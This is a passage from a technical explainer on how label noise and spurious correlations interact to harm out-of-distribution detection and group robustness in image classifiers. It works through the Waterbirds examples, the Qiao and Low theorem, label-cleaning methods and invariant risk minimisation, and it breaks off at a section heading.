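Class-conditional noise, by contrast, can change the order of MSP scores even for an ideal classifier. For two classes, *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that such noise preserves a ranking by the probability of one class. MSP, however, ranks inputs by the probability of whichever class is most likely. In the earlier example, 20% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have the wrong label. If an image shows a waterbird with probability $p$, it is labeled "waterbird" with probability $0.8p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.75p + 0.05$. The MSP score of an image that is certainly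 a waterbird therefore drops from 1 to 0.80. An image that is a landbird with probability 0.90 drops only to 0.875, so it now scores higher.

An ideal classifier would therefore cope best with uniform noise.

### What happened in the experiments

In the experiments, however, most detectors performed better with real noise than with synthetic noise, and uniform noise generally did the most harm. The table gives the AUROC of MSP in per cent, using the best of the 18 classifiers trained on each label set.

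| Training set | η | Clean labels | Real noise | Class-conditional | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 91.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random worker | 17% | 91.3 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst label | 40% | 91.3 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 26% | 80.5 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 40% | 79.9 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
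| Clothing1M | 38% | 77.6 | 66.0 | 72.4 | 73.9 |

Choosing the best classifier by its test result makes every figure optimistic, and gaps of a point or two mean little. Uniform noise is the worst kind for MSP in only three of the six rows, but it is the worst for the energy score in all five CIFAR comparisons. With 40% wrong CIFAR-10 labels, for example, the energy score reached 83.0% with real noise, 81.4% with class-conditional noise and 77.4% with uniform noise.

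Clothing1M is a clear exception, since real noise did the most damage to MSP there, by more than six points. This is possibly because shop keywords are wrong in systematic ways. If sellers describe many sweaters as "knitwear", which is a separate class in this dataset, even an ideal classifier would be unsure about those pictures, and their scores would fall towards those of OOD inputs. Nobody has tested this explanation. Energy also did as well on Clothing1M with class-conditional noise (85.3%) as with clean labels (85.2%). The ranking of noise types is therefore a tendency that depends on the dataset and the detector.

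Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute the tendency to where the labelling errors fall. Annotators mostly mislabel ambiguous pictures and similar classes, so a network can learn to be unsure about those and stay confident about the rest. Uniform noise has no such pattern, so the network becomes less confident about all ID inputs. But by the derivation above, an even loss of confidence would not change the MSP ranking, so some other effect must disturb it. The candidates are finite data, memorisation and distorted features.

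### Finite data

The derivation uses exact probabilities, but a network has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) makes the same distinction. It notes that with two classes, uniform noise doesn't change the ideal decision rule if the noise rate is below 50%, but the noisy probabilities still have to be estimated from the training data.

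Uniform label noise squeezes the scores together, so estimation errors matter more. In the ten-class example, it shrinks the gap between the two inputs' top probabilities from 0.35 to 0.19. Suppose the input with the higher value is ID and the other is OOD, and the network's estimate of each value has a random, roughly normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ID input scores higher 99% of the time without the noise and 92% of the time with it.

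Wrong labels also make the estimates less precise. If a network estimated a picture's class probabilities only from the labels of 50 similar training images, the standard error for a class with a true share of 95% would be about 3 percentage points. With 40% uniform label noise, the recorded share would fall to 57% and the standard error would rise to about 7 points.

With real label noise, many pictures avoid both effects. A clear photograph of a ship will usually be labeled correctly even if 40% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, so the network can still learn to be very confident about such ships.

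### Memorisation

Large networks that train for long enough fit individual labels, including wrong ones. In the ten-class example, an ideal classifier would give the recorded class of a clear picture a probability of at most about 0.6. A network that has memorised the training set gives almost every recorded label a probability close to 1, so its confidence no longer follows the straight line in the derivation.

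Memorisation harms detection even when the labels are clean. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the FPR95 of the energy score while a network trained on CIFAR-10. It was lowest around epoch 60 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose, although the loss on ID test images was still falling. The images the network learned only in the last 40 epochs were mostly atypical examples of their class. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fitting these images made the network more confident on OOD inputs too. Wrongly labelled images are extremely atypical of their labelled class, so this effect should be stronger with noisy labels.

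Synthetic noise tends to do more harm than real noise, and memorisation alone cannot explain why. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced the relabelled CIFAR sets, reports that networks memorise human errors more easily than synthetic errors with the same class confusions. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), a later case study on CIFAR-10, also found more memorisation of human errors, using a different measure. If the amount of memorisation determined the harm, real noise should have done more damage than synthetic class-conditional noise.

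### Distorted features

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to separate an image from others that look like it. If one of two similar cat photographs is labelled "truck", the network must move their feature vectors far apart using differences that don't carry over to new cats. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Memorization-Dilation* that this makes the network place new images less consistently, so each class's cluster spreads out.

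They tested this on pairs of classes from four image datasets, using a network with nine hidden layers. They replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels with random ones, about half of which would match the true label by chance. They measured memorisation as the distance between the features of mislabelled training images and the average of their true class. They also measured how widely the features of each class's test images were scattered, relative to the distance between classes. With the standard loss, the square root of this scatter grew roughly in proportion to memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too high.

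Wider clusters make detection harder because they leave less empty space around and between the classes. An unfamiliar input is more likely to land close to a training example, and a genuine cat is more likely to land far from other cats. Nguyen and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) did in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*. As they raised the rate of uniform noise, the feature clusters lost their shape and the kNN detector's false positive rate rose. This damage can also affect output-based scores, since the last layer computes the logits from the same features.

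Distorted features might also account for the ranking of noise types. A person who mislabels a cat as a dog has probably seen a cat that looks like a dog, so its features need not move far to fit the wrong label, whereas a random label may require a cat's features to move into the truck cluster. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that at low and moderate noise rates, a given amount of memorisation widened the clusters by about the same amount under different noise models. If the explanation is right, the difference must come from how far the mislabelled images move. None of these experiments separates the effect of distorted features from the effects of memorisation and finite data.

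### Stopping training early

If memorisation is part of the problem, stopping training before it sets in should help. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) shows theoretically that, under its assumptions, a large network first fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones, as long as its weights stay close to their starting values.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saved each network both at the epoch with the highest accuracy on clean validation labels and at the end of training, after 100 to 500 epochs depending on the network. For almost all detectors, the earlier version had higher detection scores more often than not. But for a given loss of accuracy, detection could fall faster in the early versions than in the final ones, most of all for a detector that rescales the logits to fit the validation labels.

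Clean validation labels may not exist in practice. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that noisy ones can take their place if training stops when accuracy on them starts to fall. For uniform noise, this works because measured accuracy rises with true accuracy, in the same linear relationship as before. A correct prediction matches the recorded label with probability $1-\eta$ and a wrong one with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. With ten classes and $\eta = 0.4$, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 49%, and 70% as 43%. Because the noise shrinks the differences between epochs, picking the right one takes more validation images.

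The epoch with the best accuracy may not be the best one for OOD detection. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, detection peaked while the classifier's accuracy on test images was still improving. Choosing the epoch by detection performance would require OOD examples.

### Pretrained networks and similar classes

The main experiments in the 2024 study made detection easier by using OOD images that looked nothing like the training images, but harder by training the networks from scratch on noisy data. In practice, most developers start from a pretrained network, and the unfamiliar classes may closely resemble the known ones.

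Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore ran a second test with ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the networks on half of the classes in a collection of bird species or aircraft models and used the other half as OOD inputs, sorted into easy, medium and hard sets. These collections have no real noisy labels, so the researchers used uniform label noise at 10% and 20%. Detection got worse as the noise rate rose and as the unfamiliar classes became harder to distinguish. Both the overall AUROC and the AUROC on ID errors moved towards 50%, so pretraining did not remove the problem.

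How much wrong labels harm OOD detection can depend on the OOD inputs. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and with labels that human annotators got wrong 40% of the time, using MSP as the score. Accuracy fell from 83.3% with clean labels to 62.2% with wrong ones. AUROC fell from 83.2% to 71.6% when the OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 images, which resemble those in CIFAR-100, but barely changed when they were images of house numbers (81.3% and 81.4%).

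The identity shows that the second result is unusual. With 62.2% accuracy and an overall AUROC of 81.4%, the AUROC on ID errors must be at least 51%, even if every correctly classified image outscored every house number. If the AUROC on correctly classified images was a more realistic 95%, the AUROC on errors was about 59%. MSP therefore did better than chance at telling mistakes from house numbers. The median of about 50% in the larger study doesn't show such differences between individual results.

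The 2025 experiments also tested a classifier made of CLIP's image encoder, left unchanged, and a single linear layer trained on the CIFAR-100 labels. Wrong labels could therefore not distort its features. With 40% wrong labels, its accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 21 for the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC fell from 79.9% to 74.6%, a drop of 5 points compared with 12 for the ResNet-18. This fits the idea that distorted features cause part of the damage, although CLIP and the ResNet-18 also differ in size and pretraining. The remaining drop must come from the linear layer, the only part the wrong labels could affect.

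## Why label noise strengthens reliance on spurious features

The CLIP experiment shows that wrong labels can harm a linear layer even when its features stay fixed. If the training data also contain a spurious correlation, this may happen because the layer comes to rely more on the background. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) proves a version of this for a simple linear classifier trained with ERM. A classifier that learns the invariant features has fewer exceptions to memorise than one that relies on the spurious features, but wrong labels shrink that advantage.

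### Two classifiers that fit the same labels

Qiao and Low consider n training examples from two classes. Each example has a few invariant features, a few spurious features that match the class at rate r, and very many nuisance features, which are random numbers unrelated to the class. The classifier is overparameterised, meaning it has far more weights than training examples, so it can fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

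The nuisance features make it possible to memorise individual examples because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. Adding a small multiple of one example's nuisance vector to the weights changes the output for that example and hardly affects the others. Each memorised example adds roughly the same amount, C, to the squared norm of the weight vector.

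The proof compares two classifiers. One uses the invariant features and memorises the training examples they misclassify, and the other does the same with the spurious features. Both fit the training set perfectly, so their training loss is essentially the same. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss is known to converge towards the direction of the smallest-norm weight vector that classifies every training example with a fixed margin. It therefore favours whichever of the two classifiers has the smaller norm.

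### Counting the exceptions

With uniform noise at rate η, the invariant classifier has to memorise every wrong label, which makes nη exceptions. The spurious classifier has to memorise minority examples with correct labels and majority examples with wrong ones:

$$n\,[(1-r)(1-\eta) + r\eta]$$

Subtracting nη leaves $n(1-r)(1-2\eta)$, the number of extra exceptions for the spurious classifier. Let $A_{\text{inv}}$ be the squared norm of the first classifier's weights on the invariant features, and $A_{\text{spu}}$ that of the second classifier's weights on the spurious features. Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm if

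$$A_{\text{inv}} - A_{\text{spu}} \;\geq\; n(1-r)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the extra weight that the invariant features need, and the right side is how much they reduce memorisation. The numbers below are for n = 1,000 and r = 0.99.

| Noise rate η | Exceptions, invariant classifier | Exceptions, spurious classifier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10C |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5C |
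| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2C |

If the invariant features need 6C more weight than the spurious ones, the invariant classifier has the smaller norm with clean labels, but the spurious classifier has the smaller norm at 25% noise.

Label noise changes the difference between the two classifiers' exception counts only through the ten minority examples. A wrong label on a majority example is an exception for both classifiers, so it doesn't affect the difference. A wrong label on a minority example matches the background, so it removes one exception from the spurious classifier and adds one to the invariant classifier. At 25% noise, an average of 2.5 minority labels are wrong and 7.5 are correct, which reduces the average difference from 10 to 5. This has the same effect on the threshold as removing half of the minority examples.

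A very low noise rate can therefore matter if the errors fall in the minority groups. If five of the ten minority labels were wrong and all the others were correct, the threshold would be zero, even though only 0.5% of all labels would be wrong.

The meadowlark error in Waterbirds is of this kind, since most of the mislabelled landbirds presumably appear over water. If the training set has the same share of mislabelled birds as the whole photograph collection, about 90 of its 4,795 images have the wrong label, and about 85 of those show water. Only about 180 images of landbirds on water have the right label, so nearly a third of that minority group would be mislabelled. A network might also learn that meadowlarks are waterbirds instead of memorising each picture, which would make these errors even easier to fit.

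### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the invariant features alone can separate the clean data perfectly and that they need at least as much weight as the spurious ones. It also assumes that memorising an example is, on average, equally hard for both classifiers. It takes the features as given, whereas a deep network has to learn them.

The comparison covers only classifiers that use either spurious or invariant features alone. Qiao and Low point out that a classifier mixing the two can have a smaller norm than either. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which gradient descent will not converge to the purely invariant classifier, but it doesn't determine how heavily the trained classifier will rely on the background.

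The effect also depends on limited data. Qiao and Low prove that with unlimited data and a noise rate below 50%, the best classifier for the noisy labels is still at least as accurate as one that uses only the spurious features. The threshold in the theorem grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Restoring the clean-label threshold would take twice as much training data at 25% noise and five times as much at 40%.

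### The simulation

Qiao and Low tested the idea with logistic regression on artificial data, again with n = 1,000 and r = 0.99. Each example had five invariant, five spurious and 3,000 nuisance features. The invariant and spurious features had the same variance, so the setup did not make the spurious ones easier to learn.

With clean labels, the classifier was almost perfect on minority test examples, even though it was trained on only ten minority examples. As the noise rate rose, minority error increased much more than majority error. As the theorem predicts, the spurious classifier had the larger norm with clean labels and tended to have the smaller one with noisy labels. The classifier trained on all features also moved closer to the spurious one. More training data reduced both minority and majority error.

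A second experiment used coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the class in 85% of the training images but indicated the wrong class in 90% of the test images. ERM's test accuracy fell from 97.1% with clean labels to 77.8% at 10% noise and 39.5% at 25%. The task had two classes, so an accuracy well below 50% means the network was following the colour.

### Weaker evidence from photographs

Results on photographs are less consistent. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. On a version of Waterbirds split into two training environments, Qiao and Low found that 10% noise lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 64.6%. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a much smaller drop for ERM on standard Waterbirds, from 68.7% to 64.8% at 10% noise and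 62.9% at 30%. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 48.7% with clean labels to 48.5% at 30% noise.

In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, average accuracy fell more than worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy dropped from 96.9% to 89.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.2% to 85.8% on CelebA. In the simulation, by contrast, accuracy fell most for the minority groups.

The two Waterbirds results agree closely at 10% noise and differ mainly before noise is added. A classifier that already relies heavily on the background may have less accuracy to lose. Qiao and Low offer two other explanations for weak effects on real images. First, pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less. On their version of Waterbirds at 10% noise, the ERM network had fitted only 28% of the wrong labels, whereas the theorem assumes it fits all of them. Second, gender may be harder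 to learn than hair colour in CelebA, so the spurious feature may not be the easier one.

### When better accuracy goes with worse generalisation

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence that the two flaws interact, though it studies OOD generalisation rather than detection. Models that are more accurate on ID test data are usually also more accurate on the same classes in new conditions, and the paper examines when this relationship breaks down.

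In one study, researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images of 30 kinds of object, with a spurious correlation between object and geographic region. When the labels were clean, networks with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy were also more accurate in new conditions. When the label noise probability was 0.5, this relationship reversed among networks that had fitted every training label, so those with higher ID accuracy were less accurate in new conditions. Among networks that had not fully fitted the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early, the relationship was weaker but still positive. The reversal therefore required memorised label noise, and further tests indicated that it also required the spurious correlation.

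The proposed mechanism resembles Qiao and Low's. The features that define the class cannot explain a wrong label, so the network has to put weight on other features to memorise the label. Its predictions then change when those features do.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether more data helps. In a linear simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy in new conditions. The results probably differ because the test data differ. In Qiao and Low's simulation, the nuisance features are random noise with the same distribution in training and testing, so putting weight on them does limited harm. Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features in a direction that works against the classifier's weights, and the classifier puts more weight on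 those features as the number of mislabelled examples grows.

### Minority examples look like labelling errors

The second interaction affects methods for repairing flawed data. A classifier that relies on the background has a high loss on both correctly labelled waterbirds on land and mislabelled waterbirds on water. Methods for cleaning labels tend to discard examples with a high loss, while many methods for reducing spurious correlations give them more weight.

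In the earlier worked example with r = 0.9, the bird contributes 2 to the log-odds and the background contributes 2.20. The table shows what happens with 10% uniform label noise, listing the loss on the recorded label and the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which measures how evenly the classifier divides its probability between the classes.

| Training example | Share of the data | Loss | Entropy |
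|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group, correct label | 81% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Minority group, correct label | 9% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Minority group, wrong label | 1% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Majority group, wrong label | 9% | 4.21 | 0.08 |

A filter that discarded the 9% of examples with the highest loss would remove only mislabelled examples. If it discarded 18%, it would also remove every correctly labelled minority example. Both filters would keep the mislabelled minority examples, because their labels match the background. A method that gave extra weight to the examples with the highest loss would upweight the mislabelled majority examples first.

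The simplest filter for wrong labels uses each example's loss in the last training epoch. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares it with many variants, such as averaging over epochs or measuring the gap between the logit of the recorded class and the highest other logit. All of these measure how far the network's prediction is from the label, so any of them can flag a correctly labeled minority example.

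In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) counted the examples that label-noise filters remove. They trained networks on digits whose colour matched the class 99% of the time and replaced 10% of the labels at random, which produced almost 5,000 wrong labels. Nearly all the filters removed almost all of the wrong labels, but they also discarded valuable, correctly labelled minority examples, whose colour did not match their class. When Ahn and Yun gave the minority examples 50 times the normal weight during training, the filters could remove the wrong labels and keep the minority. This weighting requires knowing which examples belong to the minority, so the test demonstrates the cause of the problem but doesn't provide a practical solution.

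Accuracy also fell on test digits without the colour correlation, where ordinary training reached 39.2%. Six of seven methods for noisy labels did worse, with accuracies between 19.5% and 31.0%, and the seventh reached 41.9%. Three of four methods for spurious correlations also did worse than ordinary training, while the fourth, Just Train Twice (JTT), reached 63.2%.

JTT did far worse on Waterbirds. It trains one classifier, then trains a second on a set that repeats the training images the first got wrong many times. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% with clean labels to 6.0% at 20% label noise. Its average accuracy at that noise rate was 13.5%, so the second classifier misclassified most birds.

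This probably happens because the repeated set consists mostly of mislabeled images. With r = 0.95 and 20% noise, 19% of all training images are majority examples with wrong labels, and only 4% are minority examples with correct labels. If the first classifier gets both kinds wrong, the repeated set contains nearly five mislabeled majority images for every correctly labeled minority image. Within the majority groups, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so repeating the mislabeled images more than four times makes wrong labels more common.

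*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tests SELF, a method that retrains only the last layer. SELF keeps the misclassified examples with the highest loss, which in the worked example are the mislabelled ones. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% label noise.

The damage depends on the dataset and the method. On coloured digits, SELF lost only about two points at 10% noise. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) compares methods on digits with 1% random labels. All gave perfect results except one that gives extra weight to minority examples, which did far worse. Its accuracy peaked at the beginning of training, before the extra weight took effect.

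### Telling the two apart

One way to separate minority examples from wrongly labelled ones is to use the entropy of the classifier's output, which is computed without the label. In the worked example, entropy is 0.69 for minority examples and 0.08 for majority ones, whether or not their labels are correct. This works only if the classifier has not memorised the wrong labels.

END, the method of Oh and colleagues, therefore trains a network with a loss that resists label noise and a penalty on overconfidence, and averages over several saved versions of that network. It then trains a second network on a set that repeats the images for which the first gave high-entropy predictions. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, minority images made up as much as 30% of the images selected for repetition, compared with 5% of the training set. This was enough to keep worst-group accuracy above 80%.

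Ahn and Yun also use entropy. They first train a network mainly on low-loss examples, which are mostly majority examples with correct labels. They then sample high-entropy examples more often and train the final network with a noise-resistant loss. The method raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 39.2% to 91.8%. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the type of image corruption predicts the class, it raised accuracy only from 25.4% to 26.1%, so entropy is not a general solution.

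Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before looking for minority examples, giving each training image the majority label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. The table compares percentage worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Oh and colleagues) | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| JTT (Oh and colleagues) | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
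| END (Oh and colleagues) | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| SELF (Stromberg and colleagues) | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SELF after label correction (Stromberg and colleagues) | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |

The last two rows come from an easier test, in which Stromberg and colleagues used features from a network trained on clean labels and added noise only to the data for retraining the last layer. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that label correction helps much less when the noise affects the whole training process, and even less when the noise is concentrated in minority groups. A likely reason is that a mislabelled minority image then has mislabelled neighbours, which outvote the correct label.

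Jo and colleagues instead use a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. They build a reference set that gives minority groups more weight, and calculate how well each training example matches reference examples with the same label. Mislabelled examples and overrepresented majority examples match poorly, so they receive less weight. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, including when noise is concentrated in minority groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a carefully labelled set with known groups, and reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the other labels are corrupted. Many real datasets lack the correct labels and group information that both methods need.

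### What this suggests for detection

No published experiment appears to have varied both r and the noise rate and measured OOD detection. Ming et al. and Zohrabi et al. varied r, while Humblot-Renaux et al. varied the noise. Jo et al. say that even research on classification has largely overlooked the combination of the two flaws. The existing tests of r also had some label noise, because Waterbirds contains the meadowlark error and CelebA's attribute labels are known to contain mistakes.

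Predictions about detection must therefore be inferred from results about classification. If noise makes a classifier rely less on the bird, spurious OOD inputs should become hard to detect at a lower r than they would without noise. In the worked example at r = 0.7, the waterbird on land has an MSP of 0.76 and the empty lake has 0.70. If noise reduced the bird's contribution from 2 to 1.5 and left the background's unchanged, the MSP of the waterbird on land would fall to 0.66, below that of the lake. Uniform noise should then harm detection of spurious OOD inputs more at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.5, where the background does not predict the label.

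The same shift would cause more ID errors in the minority groups, and most detectors give misclassified ID inputs scores similar to those of OOD inputs. The effect on AUROC and FPR95 depends on how common minority examples are in the test set. If they make up only 1% of ID inputs, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs can reject them all, and neither measure will change much. If they make up half, as in the Waterbirds test set, both could worsen considerably.

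The prediction could fail for the same reasons that ERM's worst-group accuracy barely changed on CelebA. A pretrained network may memorise too few wrong labels, or the spurious feature may be no easier to learn than the invariant one. The theorem also concerns the weights of a linear classifier on given features. A kNN score computed from a frozen, pretrained network doesn't use those weights, so this mechanism should not affect it.

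## Invariant risk minimisation and why it barely improves detection

If an empty lake scores like a bird because the classifier relies on the background, the obvious remedy is to train a classifier that doesn't, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known attempt. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) designed IRM for OOD generalisation in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and Ming and colleagues later tested whether it also helps detection. It barely changed the average scores, but the reason is less clear than their paper suggests.

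### The objective

IRM needs training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The background predicts the label better in one country than in the other, while a cow's shape predicts it equally well in both. Shuffling all the pictures into one training set hides this difference.

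Let $R^e(f)$ be the average loss of a classifier $f$ in environment $e$, and split the classifier into a representation $\phi$ and a final classifier $w$ on top of it. The IRM objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Without the constraint, this is ERM on the combined data. The constraint requires the same final classifier to be the best possible for each environment separately. A representation that includes the background should violate this constraint, because the best weight on the background differs between the two countries.

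Checking the constraint exactly would mean refitting the final classifier for every environment whenever $\phi$ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight $\alpha$:

$$\min_f \sum_e \Big[ R^e(f) + \alpha \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot f) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies all the logits. If making the classifier slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in environment $e$, the gradient isn't zero and the penalty is positive.

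Suppose a classifier uses only the background and adds $b$ to the log-odds of the matching class. The best value of $b$ is 1.39 in an environment with r = 0.8 and 2.20 in one with r = 0.9. ERM on the combined data gives $b$ = 1.73 and a confidence of 0.85, which is too high in the first environment and too low in the second. The gradient in each environment is $b(\sigma(b) - r)$, so the penalty before weighting is 1.73² × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.015. The penalty is zero only at $b = 0$, where the classifier ignores the background.

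The penalty has little effect unless its weight $\alpha$ is large. With $\alpha$ = 1, the best value of $b$ is still about 1.70, but with $\alpha$ = 100 it is close to zero. Even then, training may not reach that value, because as $b$ falls from 1.73 to 0, the penalty first rises to 0.036 at about $b$ = 0.8. Gradient descent that started from the ERM solution would stop at about $b$ = 1.6. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the penalty is non-convex in general, so it can have such false minima. Training may avoid them in a real network, which has many more parameters.

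The other objectives in the comparison pursue the same goal differently:

- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss.
- V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) adds a penalty on the variance of the losses $R^e$ between environments.
- Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains the features so that a second network can't tell which environment a picture comes from, and its conditional version (CDANN) does this within each class.

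### Detection results by training objective

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with each objective and computed the energy score on spurious OOD inputs, which were empty scenes for Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and bald men for CelebA at r ≈ 0.8. The table gives means and standard deviations in per cent.

| Training objective | Waterbirds, FPR95 | Waterbirds, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC |
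|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 81.0 ± 4.5 | 71.3 ± 4.1 | 82.0 ± 2.6 |
| IRM | 72.4 ± 13.3 | 81.3 ± 5.2 | 70.1 ± 3.7 | 82.7 ± 3.3 |
| GroupDRO | 70.8 ± 11.5 | 82.9 ± 4.6 | 68.8 ± 4.6 | 83.4 ± 3.1 |
| V-REx | 73.8 ± 15.3 | 81.3 ± 5.0 | 72.4 ± 3.2 | 81.9 ± 3.2 |
| DANN | 72.8 ± 13.5 | 81.1 ± 6.2 | 70.0 ± 7.5 | 82.3 ± 9.9 |
| CDANN | 72.4 ± 14.2 | 82.1 ± 3.5 | 69.9 ± 4.2 | 82.9 ± 4.6 |

IRM lowers FPR95 by 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, while GroupDRO lowers it by 3.4 and 2.5. With four runs per objective, all four differences are smaller than their standard errors, which are about 9 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA.

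The Waterbirds runs vary too much to rule out an effect of IRM. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 25-point improvement to a 21-point deterioration. The CelebA interval is narrower, from an 8-point improvement to a 6-point deterioration. The alternative to ERM has a lower FPR95 in nine of the ten comparisons, so a small real gain is possible, but the five comparisons on each dataset share the same ERM runs and are therefore not independent. Even an 8-point gain on CelebA would leave the detector accepting more than 60% of the bald men.

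### A shortcut that satisfies the constraint

Ming and colleagues explain the result with a theoretical model. It has two classes, $y = 1$ with prior probability π and $y = -1$. The invariant features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$ in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $v_e$, and both can change with the environment $e$.

In such a model, a feature with mean $\pm m$ and variance $v$ contributes $2m/v$ times its value to the log-odds. The best weight on a single spurious feature therefore changes between environments, and the IRM constraint should exclude it. Lemma 2 shows that a combination of spurious features can escape. If there are E environments, E is at most $d_e$, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, then there is a direction $u$ of length one and a positive number β such that

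$$\frac{u^\top \mu_e}{v_e} = \beta \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

This is a system of E linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, so it has a solution whenever the means are linearly independent. The optimal weight on the combination $s = u^\top z_e$, where $z_e$ is the vector of spurious features, is 2β in every environment. A representation made of the invariant features and $s$ satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower training loss than the invariant features alone because $s$ carries extra information about the label. IRM therefore selects it.

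Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) present the construction in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also show that if the spurious combination separates the classes better than the invariant features do, a classifier that drops the invariant features can satisfy the constraint with fewer errors.

Suppose waterbird photographs come from a coast and a marsh, and two spurious features measure how much open water and how many reeds a picture shows. Both are relative to the average picture, so they can be negative. Each feature has variance 1, and its mean for landbirds is the negative of its mean for waterbirds.

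| | Coast | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for waterbirds (open water, reeds) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.1) |
| Best weights on the two features | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Mean of $s$ = 0.6 × water + 0.8 × reeds, for waterbirds | 1 | 1 |
| Best weight on $s$ | 2 | 2 |

A weight of 2 on $s$ is best in both places, although no fixed pair of weights on water and reeds is. By IRM's criterion, $s$ is therefore as reliable as beak shape.

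Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the bird adds 2 to the log-odds of its class and that the classes are equally common. A waterbird on a typical waterbird background has log-odds of 2 + 2 = 4 and an MSP of 0.98. A waterbird on a typical landbird background has log-odds of 2 − 2 = 0 and an MSP of 0.50. A reedy lake with no bird has $s$ = 1, log-odds of 2 and an MSP of 0.88, so it scores higher than the waterbird on the landbird background.

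Theorem 1 generalises this. It considers an OOD input whose other features are at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, which means they provide no evidence for either class. The classifier then gives it the probability

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta s + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 is possible, because the input only needs to have

$$s = \frac{1}{2\beta} \log \frac{c\,(1-\pi)}{\pi\,(1-c)}$$

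In the example, a confidence of 0.99 requires $s$ = 2.30.

### How common such inputs are

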